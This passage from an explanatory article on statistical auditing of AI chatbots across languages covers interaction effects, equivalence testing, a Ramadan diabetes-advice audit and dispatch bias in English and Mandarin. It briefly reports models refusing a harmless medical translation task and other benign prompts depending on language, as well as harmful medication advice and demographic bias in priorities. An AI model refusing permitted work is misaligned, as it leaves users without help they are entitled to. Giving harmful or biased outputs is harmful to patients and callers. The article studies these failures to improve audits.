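- Norwegian question, English answer: 427.8 − 159.7 = 268.1
- English question, Norwegian answer: 427.8 − 224.3 = 203.5
- Norwegian question, Norwegian answer: 427.8 − 159.7 − 224.3 + 300.7 = 344.5

The effect of a Norwegian question is −159.7 words only when the answer is in English. When the answer is in Norwegian, the interaction also applies, and the effect is −159.7 + 300.7 = +141.0 words. The two effects average about −9 words.

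The paper calls −159.7 and −224.3 "main effects" and concludes that a Norwegian question shortens the answer. In the terms used here, they are simple effects, and the conclusion is true only of English answers. The mistake is easy to make because statistical software often labels such coefficients with only the factor's name. Levy (2014), in *Using R formulae to test for main effects*, warns that when a regression includes an interaction, the coefficient for one factor gives that factor's effect when the other factor equals zero.

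What zero stands for depends on how the analyst codes the languages. Baseline coding (also called treatment or dummy coding) gives one language the value 0 and the other 1. Centred coding can use −½ and +½, so that zero falls midway between the languages and each coefficient is an average. Applied to the cell means in the table, three codings give these results:

| Coding | Coefficient for the question | Coefficient for the answer | Interaction |
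|---|---|---|---|
| English 0, Norwegian 1 | −159.6 | −224.0 | +300.4 |
| Norwegian 0, English 1 | −140.8 | −76.4 | +300.4 |
| English −½, Norwegian +½ | −9.4 | −73.8 | +300.4 |

Norwegian questions seem to shorten answers when English is the baseline, while English questions seem to shorten them when Norwegian is the baseline. Each result is correct for answers in the baseline language, and all three codings predict the same four cell means. Some analysts use −1 and +1 instead, which halves the two language coefficients and divides the interaction by four.

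The choice of coding also determines whether the same data show a statistically significant effect of question language. Under one coding, the estimate of −159.7 is more than 19 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Under another, the average effect is −9, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of about 5.9 words, which gives a 95% interval from about −21 to +2 and a p-value of about 0.11.

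The reverse can also happen. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018), a tutorial on contrast coding, gives an example in which one factor has an effect of exactly zero at the other factor's baseline level and 20 at the other factor's second level. The test of the first factor shows no effect under baseline coding (p > 0.999) but an average effect of 10 under centred coding (p = 0.04). The interaction test is the same under both.

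Centred coding gives both answer languages equal weight, which is itself a choice. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) shows how to weight the simple effects by how people will use a system. If 90% of users wanted Norwegian answers and 10% wanted English ones, the weighted effect of a Norwegian question would be 0.9 × 140.8 − 0.1 × 159.6, or about +111 words. If an auditor publishes all four cell means, readers can apply the weights that suit their own service.

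### Reading an interaction that reverses sign

When the effect of question language changes direction depending on the answer language, the auditor should report the effect for each answer language before any average. For example, the report could say that "Norwegian questions got English answers that were 160 words shorter and Norwegian answers that were 141 words longer." It would be accurate to say that question language had little effect on average, but that would not describe the answers in either language.

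*Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, an article on testing interactions, points out that some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose switching language cuts one model's answers from 200 words to 100 and another's from 100 to 50. Measured in words, the effects are −100 and −50, so there is an interaction, but it disappears in percentages because both effects are −50%. An interaction in which one effect is an increase and the other a decrease remains on any scale that ranks longer answers above shorter ones. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis on a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional changes, a Norwegian question still shortened English answers by 36%, and the coefficients imply that it lengthened Norwegian answers by 69%.

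With two languages in each role, the interaction can also be described by comparing answers in the same language as the question with answers in the other language. Answers averaged 386 words when the languages matched and 236 when they differed. This 150-word difference is half the interaction.

The researchers added an instruction to the question only when the question and answer languages differed, either "answer in Norwegian" or a request in Norwegian for an answer in English. That instruction may itself have made the answers shorter, and this design cannot separate its effect from that of the language mismatch. If it cut 150 words from the answers in both mixed cells, it would explain the whole reversal, and asking in Norwegian would shorten answers by about 9 words, whichever language they were in.

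The paper's abstract describes comparisons within one answer language as free of confounding, but they have this problem too, since each compares a cell that has the instruction with one that does not. The average effects are safer because if the instruction shortened answers equally in both mixed cells, that effect would cancel out. An auditor could avoid the problem by naming the answer language in all four cells.

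The size of the effects also varies by model. When the question was in English, GPT-4o's answers were 385 words shorter in Norwegian than in English, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's were only 45 words shorter. An interaction of 300 words is easy to detect, but auditors will usually be looking for much smaller ones, which take far more questions to detect.

### Length is not quality

These word counts don't show that anyone received a worse answer, because a shorter answer may leave out either a warning or padding.

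Word counts understate the length of Norwegian answers relative to English ones, because Norwegian joins words that English writes separately. All-Norwegian answers had 20% fewer words than all-English ones but 31% more tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Three of the five models had a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, and the researchers found 110 answers that stopped without closing punctuation. Of these, 58 were all-Norwegian and 14 all-English, or about 17% and 4% of the answers in those conditions. Some may have been lists that lacked a final full stop. But the same token limit can cut off answers to Norwegian speakers more often, and it probably made the all-Norwegian average too low.

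To compare meaning, Nguyen and colleagues used software that converts each answer into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The average similarity was about 0.83, where identical answers would score 1. This suggests that the answers had similar content, but two medical answers could score highly even if only one mentioned a dangerous side effect.

Answer length reveals little about content, as a question about infant formula shows. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked the question in English and answered in English, it recommended American brands. When it answered the same English question in Norwegian, it listed brands for the Norwegian market and told parents to check that a product met Norwegian health requirements. The model seems to have used the answer language as a clue to where the user lived. That would probably suit a parent in Oslo, but a Norwegian-speaking parent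 in Minnesota would probably prefer the American recommendations. The researchers did not score whether either set of recommendations was sound.

The clearest sign of worse service is in the refusals, which the length analysis left out. All 26 followed Norwegian questions. Twenty were responses to two requests to translate medical text, which every model refused in Norwegian whichever answer language the researchers asked for. Since the task was harmless and every model refused it, the prompts may have been faulty. The other six came from three models that declined to discuss whether genetically modifying humans is ethical. These models refused the question in Norwegian but answered it in English, for both answer languages. Refusals here depended only on the language of the question, with no interaction with the answer language, but one question is too few to generalise from.

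### Three roles in English, Spanish and Chinese

Zhan and colleagues varied the languages of the instruction, the source text and the answer independently among English, Spanish and Chinese, giving 27 combinations. They prepared 90 short items in every combination, gave the resulting 2,430 prompts to each of 20 models, and measured whether the models succeeded at the task. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from DeepSeek and Qwen.

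The items came in three equal groups. One asked for a writer's real opinion behind ironic or misleading wording. Another asked for the final time, place or contact after a series of changes. The third asked the model to describe an update, such as a workshop moving from Room 401 to Room 327.

An answer succeeded only if it had the right meaning, used the required language and followed the format instructions. A Chinese answer that gave the right room but wrote it as "Room 327" failed on language, while the number alone would have passed. On average, models met each requirement about 90% of the time but met all three only 74.5% of the time.

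| Language | Success when it was the instruction language | Success when it was the source language | Success when it was the answer language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.4% | 72.9% | 81.9% |
| Spanish | 75.5% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| Chinese | 73.7% | 75.0% | 70.6% |

The answer language mattered most. In a regression that adjusted for the model and the item, the success rate fell by 10.8 percentage points when the answer had to be in Spanish instead of English (95% interval 7.0 to 14.7) and by 11.3 points when it had to be in Chinese (7.3 to 15.3). The effects of the instruction language were close to zero. The success rate was about 3 points higher with Spanish source text than with English.

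This regression also uses English as the baseline, but its coefficients are average effects because the equation has no interaction terms and every combination has the same number of prompts. Zhao and Ding prove that omitting the interaction in a balanced two-by-two design gives the ordinary main effects, and the table above shows the same result here (81.9 − 71.1 = 10.8). To interpret a coefficient for "Spanish" or "Norwegian", a reader therefore needs to know both the baseline language and whether the equation includes an interaction.

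Even a correct main effect may not apply to someone who uses only one language. Success averaged 82.9% when all three roles used the same language and 69.4% when only the answer language differed. If every all-English prompt had succeeded, the all-Spanish and all-Chinese prompts would still have averaged (3 × 82.9 − 100) / 2 = 74%, more than the 71% average for all answers in those languages. Models therefore did better at answering in Spanish and Chinese when the rest of the prompt was in the same language. The 11-point falls combine single-language prompts with many that required a model to switch languages, so they do not measure the gap between an all-Spanish and an all-English user.

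The number of languages mattered less than their roles. Prompts with three different languages succeeded 70.5% of the time, slightly more often than prompts where only the answer language differed, though which of the two was harder varied by model.

The size of the fall also depended on the task. When the answer was just a final time, place or name, models succeeded 74.6% of the time in Chinese and 74.3% in English. The strict language rule explains part of the fall on the other tasks, and bilingual users may not mind an English room name. But accuracy of meaning, which was scored separately, also fell from 94.2% in English to 88.5% in Spanish and 85.1% in Chinese.

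A model judge scored meaning in two of the three groups of items. When people reviewed about 1,000 difficult cases, they agreed with the meaning scores 96% of the time for English answers but only about 89% for Spanish and Chinese ones. The published agreement rates don't show whether the judge's errors raised or lowered the scores for those two languages.

### What each result implies for repair

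A developer might try to help Norwegian speakers by translating their questions into English before the model sees them, while still asking for Norwegian answers. The table of word counts suggests this would make answers 141 words shorter than in the all-Norwegian cell, whereas someone who took the −159.7 for a main effect would expect them to be 160 words longer. Changing only the answer language to English also shortens answers, by 76 words, while changing both languages lengthens them by 83. Word counts alone don't justify choosing one option without a measure of quality, but the same mistake with accuracy scores could lead a developer to make the service worse.

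Translating the question could still help if refusals depend on its language, as they did for the question about genetic modification. The auditor would have to check that the translation did not make dangerous requests look harmless.

The results in English, Spanish and Chinese suggest that the gap comes from the language of the answer rather than the language of the question. Translating instructions or source documents into English would probably help little on those tasks. Letting the model write in English and then translating its answer for the user is more promising. Giving Spanish speakers the untranslated English answer would raise the measured score, but some of them would be unable to read it.

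Translation can fix a correct answer given in the wrong language, but it can't fix a factual error such as a wrong room number. An auditor therefore needs to score language and correctness separately. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, varies the languages of the instruction and the question across six languages and measures only whether the answer is in the intended language. That would help a developer fix language switching, but not factual errors.

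In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) compared such repairs directly on older models, including GPT-3.5. They chose separately whether to translate the instruction, source text, examples and answer, and tested up to 24 combinations across 35 languages. The best combination depended on the task. When the task was to find an answer in a passage, leaving the passage in its original language usually helped. For summaries in languages with little digital text, GPT-3.5 did better when it wrote in English and software translated the result back.

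They report that translating only some parts beat leaving everything in the original language for 90% of the languages tested, and beat translating everything for 92%. These figures overstate the benefit because they compare each standard method with whichever combination scored best on the same questions, and a top score is usually partly luck. A developer should choose the combination using one set of questions and measure the improvement on another, scoring the final text the user reads.

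## Diabetes advice for Ramadan in English and Arabic: when no significant gap is found

In the Norwegian experiment, two opposite effects of question language nearly cancelled out. Something similar happened in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, an August 2026 audit in which ChatGPT did better in Arabic and Gemini did better in English. The audit found no statistically significant difference between the languages, even though harmful or contradictory answers were 1.7 times as common in Arabic.

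During Ramadan, observant Muslims take no food, drink or medicine by mouth from dawn to sunset. People with diabetes may be exempt, but many fast anyway. Taking a normal dose of insulin without eating can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The International Diabetes Federation and a partner organisation publish a guideline on adjusting each medicine.

Researchers at King Faisal University in Saudi Arabia wrote 23 scenarios. Each gave a patient's age, type of diabetes, medicine and dose, followed by one question a patient or relative might ask. The team put every scenario to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini in English and Arabic on 1 March 2026, and again on 15 March. This produced 276 responses, 138 in each language.

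The team scored each response against the guideline. For accuracy, a response got 2 if it was fully consistent with the guideline, 1 if it was partly consistent, and 0 if it contradicted the guideline or gave harmful advice. Completeness (0 to 4) covered elements such as monitoring blood sugar and knowing when to break the fast. Safety (0 to 3) was an overall rating that reflected warnings, advice to see a clinician and harmful instructions.

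| p-value for | Language | Chatbot | Chatbot by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.791 | 0.454 | 0.082 |
| Completeness | 0.150 | 0.068 | 0.440 |
| Safety | 0.064 | 0.175 | 0.486 |

None of these is below 0.05. The paper describes the results in the last column as a sign of "consistent performance" across the two languages.

### How opposite gaps cancel

The counts of fully correct answers show what the language test for accuracy was averaging.

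| | English | Arabic | Arabic minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 of 46 (69.6%) | 38 of 46 (82.6%) | +6 answers (+13.0 points) |
| Copilot | 38 of 46 (82.6%) | 37 of 46 (80.4%) | −1 answer (−2.2 points) |
| Gemini | 36 of 46 (78.3%) | 32 of 46 (69.6%) | −4 answers (−8.7 points) |
| All three | 106 of 138 (76.8%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) | +1 answer (+0.7 points) |

The main effect of language is the average of the three gaps, (13.0 − 2.2 − 8.7) / 3 = 0.7 points. The losses for Copilot and Gemini almost cancel ChatGPT's gain.

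The interaction test could reveal these differences, but it has little power with 46 responses per cell. ChatGPT's gap is 21.7 points more favourable to Arabic than Gemini's. If all the responses were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −3 to +47 points. The two chatbots might therefore have the same language gap or very different ones. The team would have needed evidence that any difference was small before it could call their performance consistent.

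The counts do not prove that ChatGPT is better in Arabic, either. Its own gap has an interval from about −4 to +30 points.

Differences on individual questions can cancel out in the same way. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studied AI models that developers had shrunk to run on less hardware. Two shrunken versions of one model differed by just 0.58 points on 1,000 maths questions. But only the first version was right on 9.1% of the questions, and only the second was right on 8.5%. In the Ramadan audit, where the totals were 106 and 107, anywhere from 11 to 63 of the 138 pairs could be mismatched. If 11 were, English and Arabic speakers nearly always received equally good answers to the same question, but if 63 were, they often did not.

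### Similar averages, more harmful answers

Fully correct answers are only one end of the accuracy scale.

| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent with the guideline | 106 (76.8%) | 107 (77.5%) |
| Partly consistent | 21 (15.2%) | 12 (8.7%) |
| Harmful or contradictory | 11 (8.0%) | 19 (13.8%) |

The average accuracy score was almost the same in English (1.69) and Arabic (1.64). Arabic had fewer middling answers and more bad ones.

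The paper's test for accuracy was poorly suited to finding this pattern. Its statistical model assumes that language changes the odds of a better answer by the same factor at every level of the scale. (The odds are the number of answers that reach a given level divided by the number that do not.) The odds of a fully correct answer were 4% higher in Arabic than in English (107/31 against 106/32), but the odds of avoiding a harmful or contradictory answer were 46% lower (119/19 against 127/11). The model combines these opposing differences into a single estimate, and the team did not test harmful answers separately.

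A simple version of that test subtracts the English rate of harmful answers from the Arabic rate, which gives 13.8 − 8.0 = 5.8 percentage points. The ratio is 19/11, or 1.7. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.138 × 0.862/138 + 0.080 × 0.920/138) = 0.037, or 3.7 points. That gives a 95% interval of 5.8 ± 7.3, or about −1.5 to +13 points, and a p-value of 0.12. The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.85 to 3.5, so harmful answers could be slightly rarer in Arabic than in English, or more than three times as common.

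The responses are not independent, because each scenario appears 12 times. Accuracy scores for the same question on the two dates were correlated at about 0.2. If harmful answers were correlated to the same degree, the interval would widen to roughly −2 to +14 points. Pairing the English and Arabic responses could narrow it again, but the published totals do not include the results for each pair.

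The results again differed in direction between chatbots. From English to Arabic, harmful or contradictory answers fell from 7 to 5 for ChatGPT, but rose from 2 to 6 for Copilot and from 2 to 8 for Gemini. Even Gemini's rise, the largest, was not significant (p ≈ 0.09 on an exact test). An auditor who dropped ChatGPT would count 4 such answers out of 92 in English and 14 out of 92 in Arabic, with a p-value near 0.01. But that p-value would be misleading, because the auditor would have chosen which chatbot to drop after seeing the results.

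### A safety score that points the other way

Average safety scores were slightly higher in Arabic than in English, so the safety scale's nearly significant p-value of 0.064 doesn't support the claim that Arabic speakers get more dangerous advice. Gemini's Arabic answers had the highest average, 2.98 out of 3, although eight of the 46 were harmful or contradictory.

An average of 2.98 over 46 whole-number scores is possible only if 45 answers scored 3 and one scored 2. So at least seven of Gemini's eight harmful or contradictory answers received full marks for safety. By the same arithmetic, the published averages for all three chatbots imply that at least 12 of the 19 such answers in Arabic received full marks for safety.

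One explanation is that many of these answers contradicted the guideline without being dangerous, in which case "19 harmful answers" overstates the risk. Another is that answers with dangerous instructions made up the marks they should have lost by including a warning or a recommendation to see a doctor. The accuracy scale puts contradictions and harmful advice in one category, so the counts cannot show which explanation is right.

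The published averages and standard deviations also show that 121 English answers and 131 Arabic ones got full marks for safety, while 2 English answers and 4 Arabic ones scored 0 or 1. The counts of low scores are far too small to support a conclusion.

A Hong Kong study that scored usefulness and safety separately found a sharper contrast between them. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 25 questions from cancer patients to four chatbots in English and Traditional Chinese. Five clinicians rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5, then decided together whether it was unsafe. DeepSeek's average usefulness rose from 3.91 in English to 4.07 in Chinese, but its unsafe answers rose from none to five. HK Chat, a local product, gave six unsafe answers in English and one in Chinese.

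Across all four chatbots, 12 of 100 English answers and 8 of 100 Chinese ones were unsafe. These totals again combine chatbots whose differences between languages run in opposite directions. DeepSeek's five unsafe answers were all in the same language, but this is not conclusive evidence of a gap. If unsafe answers were equally likely in either language, all five would be in the same language about 6% of the time.

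### From "no significant gap" to evidence of equality

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of equal service. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this one of the most widespread errors in science. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test found no significant difference.

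The Ramadan audit was small enough to miss a twofold difference in harmful answers between the languages. If the true rate of harmful answers were 16% in Arabic and 8% in English, a test with 138 independent responses per language would detect the difference only about half the time.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual starting point. The auditor assumes that the gap is too large to ignore, and claims equality only if the data rule that out. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for researchers without specialist training. Applied to the fully correct answers, it works like this:

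1. Choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data. Suppose it is 5 percentage points in either direction.
2. Calculate the gap and its standard error. Here they are +0.7 and 5.05 points, treating responses as independent.
3. Test whether Arabic could be worse by 5 points or more. The gap is (0.7 + 5) / 5.05 = 1.13 standard errors above −5, so the one-sided p-value is 0.13.
4. Test whether Arabic could be better by 5 points or more. The gap is (5 − 0.7) / 5.05 = 0.85 standard errors below +5, so the p-value is 0.20.
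5. Claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05. Neither is.

The auditor can reach the same decision by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate. Here the interval runs from −7.6 to +9.0 points, beyond the ±5 margin at both ends. So 106 correct answers in one language and 107 in the other do not show that the chatbot's accuracy differs by less than 5 points.

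They would pass at a margin of ±10 points, but only under the 90% rule. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, calls for a 95% interval, which here runs from −9.2 to +10.6, just outside the margin. An auditor should therefore set both the margin and the confidence level in advance. A pass would also apply only to the average of the three chatbots, and ChatGPT's own 90% interval extends to +27 points.

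### Equivalent but not equal

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran a proper equivalence test between English and Korean, using logic puzzles produced by the same software with the same settings. Each model received 2,400 puzzles per language. Excluding models that failed almost completely, 12 remained, and their English scores ranged from 2.7 points below their Korean scores to 5.0 points above. All 12 passed at the preset margin of ±10 points.

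Choi and colleagues caution that passing the equivalence test does not mean equal accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest gap, solving 49.5% of the puzzles in English and 44.5% in Korean. With 2,400 puzzles in each language, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model was therefore worse in Korean, but the difference was small enough to count as equivalent under the chosen margin. The result also applies only to puzzles that translate directly. On a code-breaking task that used the letters inside Korean syllables, the same model scored 5.7%, compared with 74.3% on the English version.

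A large study of dental emergencies found a statistically significant gap between languages, but it was small on average. Bashah, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, collected 27,300 answers from five chatbots in English, Arabic and Chinese. Accuracy was 93.5% in English and 92.4% in Arabic, and the overall test of language gave a p-value of 0.01. If every answer counted separately, the 95% interval for the English advantage over Arabic would be 0.4 to 1.9 points, so the gap would be statistically significant but within a 2-point margin.

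But the team asked the same 130 questions every day for a week, and accuracy barely changed from day to day. If the repeats added no new information, the interval would run from −0.8 to +3.1 points and support neither conclusion. The average gap was also small, but DeepSeek's was larger, with an error rate of 5.2% in English and 9.2% in Arabic. ChatGPT made slightly fewer errors in Arabic than in English.

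### Choosing a margin when the outcome is harm

A margin of 10 points may be reasonable for logic puzzles but would be very hard to defend for harmful medical advice. The Ramadan audit could not pass with a margin of 5 points, because the observed gap of 5.8 points is already larger. The smallest margin it could meet under the 90% rule is about 12 points. With that margin, a harmful-answer rate of 20% in Arabic would count as equivalent to 8% in English.

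Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* recommends a smaller margin for death than for an outcome such as needing further treatment, and suggests that patients, clinicians and researchers agree on the margin beforehand. Medical trials are not always a good model for choosing one. *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* cites a review of 67 studies that counted deaths, in which the margins ranged from 0.4% to 19%.

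Converting percentages into numbers of people helps a panel judge what it is accepting. If 10,000 Arabic speakers each asked one question, a 5-point margin would allow up to 500 more harmful answers than the same number of English speakers would receive, and a 1-point margin would allow up to 100 more.

The significance of a given increase also depends on the starting rate. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* gives the example of a margin that lets a 10% risk rise to 25%, an increase of 15 points that makes the risk two and a half times as high. Five extra points would raise an 8% rate by about 60%, but would make a 1% rate six times as high. An auditor can guard against this by limiting both the difference and the ratio. The auditor also needs a minimum standard, since matching an 8% rate of harmful or contradictory advice would be a poor goal.

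If the only concern is extra risk to Arabic speakers, the auditor needs only one of the two tests. Drug regulators call this a test of non-inferior safety. Under the European Medicines Agency's approach, the whole 95% interval for the increase in harm must lie below the margin. In the Ramadan audit, the upper end of that interval is about 13 points.

Separate margins for mild and severe harm would be better than one margin for both. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had specialists rate 4,249 possible medical actions by the harm that would result from taking an inappropriate one or omitting an appropriate one. The AI systems they tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The Ramadan scoring could easily understate a severe omission. An answer with the right insulin dose and timing but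 nothing about when to break the fast might get full marks for accuracy and lose only a point for completeness.

A strict margin needs a large audit. Singh gives a formula for the number of pairs:

pairs needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of mismatched pairs / margin²

Suppose 15% of pairs contain a harmful answer in only one of the two languages, and the margin is 2 points. The formula gives 6.18 × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 2,300 pairs, compared with 138 in the Ramadan audit. If the true rate of harm is the same in both languages, this many pairs gives an 80% chance of passing the one-sided safety test. Singh presents the formula for the two-sided equivalence test, but the chance of passing that test with 2,300 pairs would be only 60%. Raising it to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which requires about 3,200 pairs. Repeated scenarios would increase the total further.

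Few auditors could afford to have experts score that many answers. For trials of effectiveness, the European Medicines Agency rejects widening the margin to suit the available sample, and advises researchers to acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate the result to the expected standard. Following that advice, the Ramadan audit would report 13.8% harmful or contradictory answers in Arabic and 8.0% in English, with the interval, and conclude that the data establish neither a disparity nor equal safety.

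### Poor measurement makes languages look alike

Noisy scoring usually makes a real difference harder to find. This is worse in an equivalence test, where it can help a chatbot pass. Suppose 16% of Arabic answers and 8% of English answers are actually harmful, and the scorer misses the same 30% of harmful answers in each language. The measured rates would be 11.2% and 5.6%, which shrinks the gap from 8 points to 5.6.

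The Ramadan audit had several weaknesses of this kind. In it, 91% of answers received full marks for safety and 76% for completeness. Scenarios that almost every answer passes reveal little about which language is better served. Harder scenarios, such as a patient with kidney disease who takes several medicines, might show any difference more clearly.

Scores also changed between 1 March and 15 March. Accuracy ratings differed for about a third of the repeated questions, and kappa was only 0.20. Safety ratings matched 83.3% of the time, but kappa was 0.02, because 91% of answers got full marks and chance alone would produce about that much agreement. The paper attributes the low kappa to this concentration of scores, which does make kappa hard to estimate. Even so, a low safety score on 1 March did little to predict a low score for the same question on 15 March.

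The chatbots may have changed their answers, or the scoring may have been inconsistent. A second person could find out which by rescoring the saved responses without seeing the first scores. If the answers vary, a patient's safety depends partly on luck, and the auditor should ask each question more times. If the scoring varies, asking more questions will not remove the bias towards finding the two languages similar.

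The evaluator also knew which chatbot had written each answer. A general preference for ChatGPT would raise its scores in both languages, so it would mostly cancel out when the languages are compared. But an evaluator who expected Gemini to be weak in Arabic might mark those answers down, which would create a false interaction between chatbot and language. The paper refers to a single evaluator. If one person scored both languages, the audit avoided the differences in strictness between raters that affected the government institutes' test.

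An and colleagues show that better checks are practical. A research assistant removed the chatbots' names and distinctive formatting and shuffled the answers before the clinicians saw them, but could not hide the language. An outside assessor who didn't know the panel's decisions later judged the safety of all 250 answers and agreed with the panel on 248. The clinicians agreed far less about usefulness, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In that study, the judgement about harm was much more reliable than the average quality score.

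## Emergency police calls in English and Mandarin: equal averages, opposite patterns

The audits so far test whether people who use one language get worse answers than people who use another. An auditor can also test whether a model's bias toward a group changes with the language. For example, an emergency dispatch system might treat a call about a Black suspect differently depending on whether the caller speaks English or Mandarin. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) reported in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* that average bias was almost the same in the two languages, but gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin and racial bias about twice as large in English.

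The team wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts. The calls in each pair described the same incident but differed in one demographic cue. The cue was Islamic dress or a Muslim name in five pairs, a description of the suspect as a Black man in five, and a change of the caller, victim or suspect from a man to a woman in five. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, gave each call one of five priority levels, adapted from a system that American dispatchers use. Level 1 needs no police response, level 4 needs officers immediately, and level 5 is for rare dangers that need specialists. Each model received every transcript 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 outputs.

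The team measured bias as a shift, the average priority with the cue minus the average without it. If a call about a man loitering averages 3.0 and the same call about a man in a turban averages 3.4, the shift is +0.4. For gender, the shift is the average for the female version minus the average for the male version. Each shift is a simple effect of the cue in one language, and any difference between the English and Mandarin shifts is an interaction between cue and language.

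This design cannot show whether Mandarin speakers get worse service overall, because nobody checked which priority was correct. If a model rated every Mandarin call one level too low, all the shifts would stay the same.

### What the overall average hides

The table gives the average absolute shift, which ignores whether the cue raised or lowered the priority.

| Cue | English | Mandarin | Mandarin minus English |
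|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | −0.034 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | +0.075 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | −0.054 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 | −0.005 |

The rise for gender almost cancels the falls for religion and race. An auditor who published only the last row would report that bias barely depends on language. The paper says the three categories rank in the same order in both languages, but in its own figures race comes above gender in English and below it in Mandarin.

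The averages also depend on the mix of calls, and a larger share of calls about violence in progress would have made every model look fairer. Six of the 15 pairs describe such violence, for example a stabbing, and the models gave these level 4 almost regardless of the cue. The average absolute shift was 0.015 for those six pairs and 0.207 for the other nine, where the right priority was less obvious.

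### Absolute values discard direction

Suppose an auditor tests four calls in each of three languages and gets these invented shifts:

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Average shift | Average absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Language B | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Language C | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

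The absolute average is the same for A, B and C, although the bias in C is the reverse of the bias in A. The ordinary average makes B look unbiased, even though the cue changed the priority of every call. An auditor should publish both averages, along with the shift for each call.

Guey and colleagues give the direction for most of the calls that did not involve violence in progress. These shifts are averages over the 11 models:

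| Cue | Call | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | Bag left at a subway station | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Religious appearance | Loitering near a monument | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Gender | Followed while walking home | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Gender | Bruises on a neighbour | +0.091 | +0.202 |
| Gender | Theft of underwear | about +0.015 | +0.167 |
| Race | Followed while walking home | −0.220 | −0.110 |
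| Race | Drunk man outside a bar | +0.116 | +0.062 |
| Race | Stolen bicycle | −0.029 | +0.022 |

In all the gender shifts, models gave female victims a higher priority than male victims, and the difference was larger in Mandarin. If the two calls about violence count as zero, the average gender shift is about +0.075 in English and +0.147 in Mandarin, close to the absolute averages. The larger "gender bias" in Mandarin is therefore mostly a larger disadvantage for male victims.

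For race, the average shift is only about −0.03 in English and −0.005 in Mandarin, because the shifts for different calls largely cancel out. The direction of a shift affects who is harmed. When a caller said that a Black man had followed them home, the models treated the call as less urgent, so the caller might wait longer for help. When the Black man was drunk outside a bar, the models treated the English calls as slightly more urgent, which could bring police to him faster. Race may not explain either result, since the other version of each call gave no racial description. A third version that mentioned a white man would show whether any racial description has the same effect.

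The paper overstates its result when it concludes that bias "inverts in direction across languages". Nine of the 15 pairs shifted the same way in both languages, three shifted in opposite directions and three did not shift. In one of the three reversals, the stolen bicycle, neither shift was distinguishable from zero. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured bias towards politicians, countries and companies, and found that language changed the size of the bias but not its direction.

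To claim that language changes a bias, an auditor has to test the difference between the shifts in the two languages. The shift for the drunk man was significant in English (p = 0.002) but not in Mandarin (p = 0.11). The two shifts differ by 0.054, and the standard error of that difference, estimated from the published p-values, is about the same size. The p-value for the difference is therefore roughly 0.3, so these results don't show that the bias exists only in English.

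### Other audits of bias across languages

The language with the larger bias can also depend on the model. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) had six models complete a personality questionnaire about a newly hired candidate, given only the candidate's sex. Claude rated women as more emotional than men by 2.04 standard deviations in Korean and 1.49 in English. GPT's gap was larger in English (1.76) than in Korean (0.93). Averaging the two models would give gaps of about 1.6 in English and 1.5 in Korean, hiding the difference between languages in each model.

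Refusal rates can also differ between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave two models 4,900 pairs of prompts about demographic groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the prompts in English and none in Swahili. A safeguard may have failed in Swahili or blocked harmless requests in English. The rate of stereotyped answers also differed between the languages by up to 12 percentage points for some kinds of group.

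*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) used Reddit posts in four languages and found the most gender bias in Spanish and the most racial and religious bias in German. Its measure is also absolute, so the ranking does not show which groups the models favoured. The posts are realistic because local users wrote them, but some of the differences may come from the posts rather than the language.

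### Noise looks like bias

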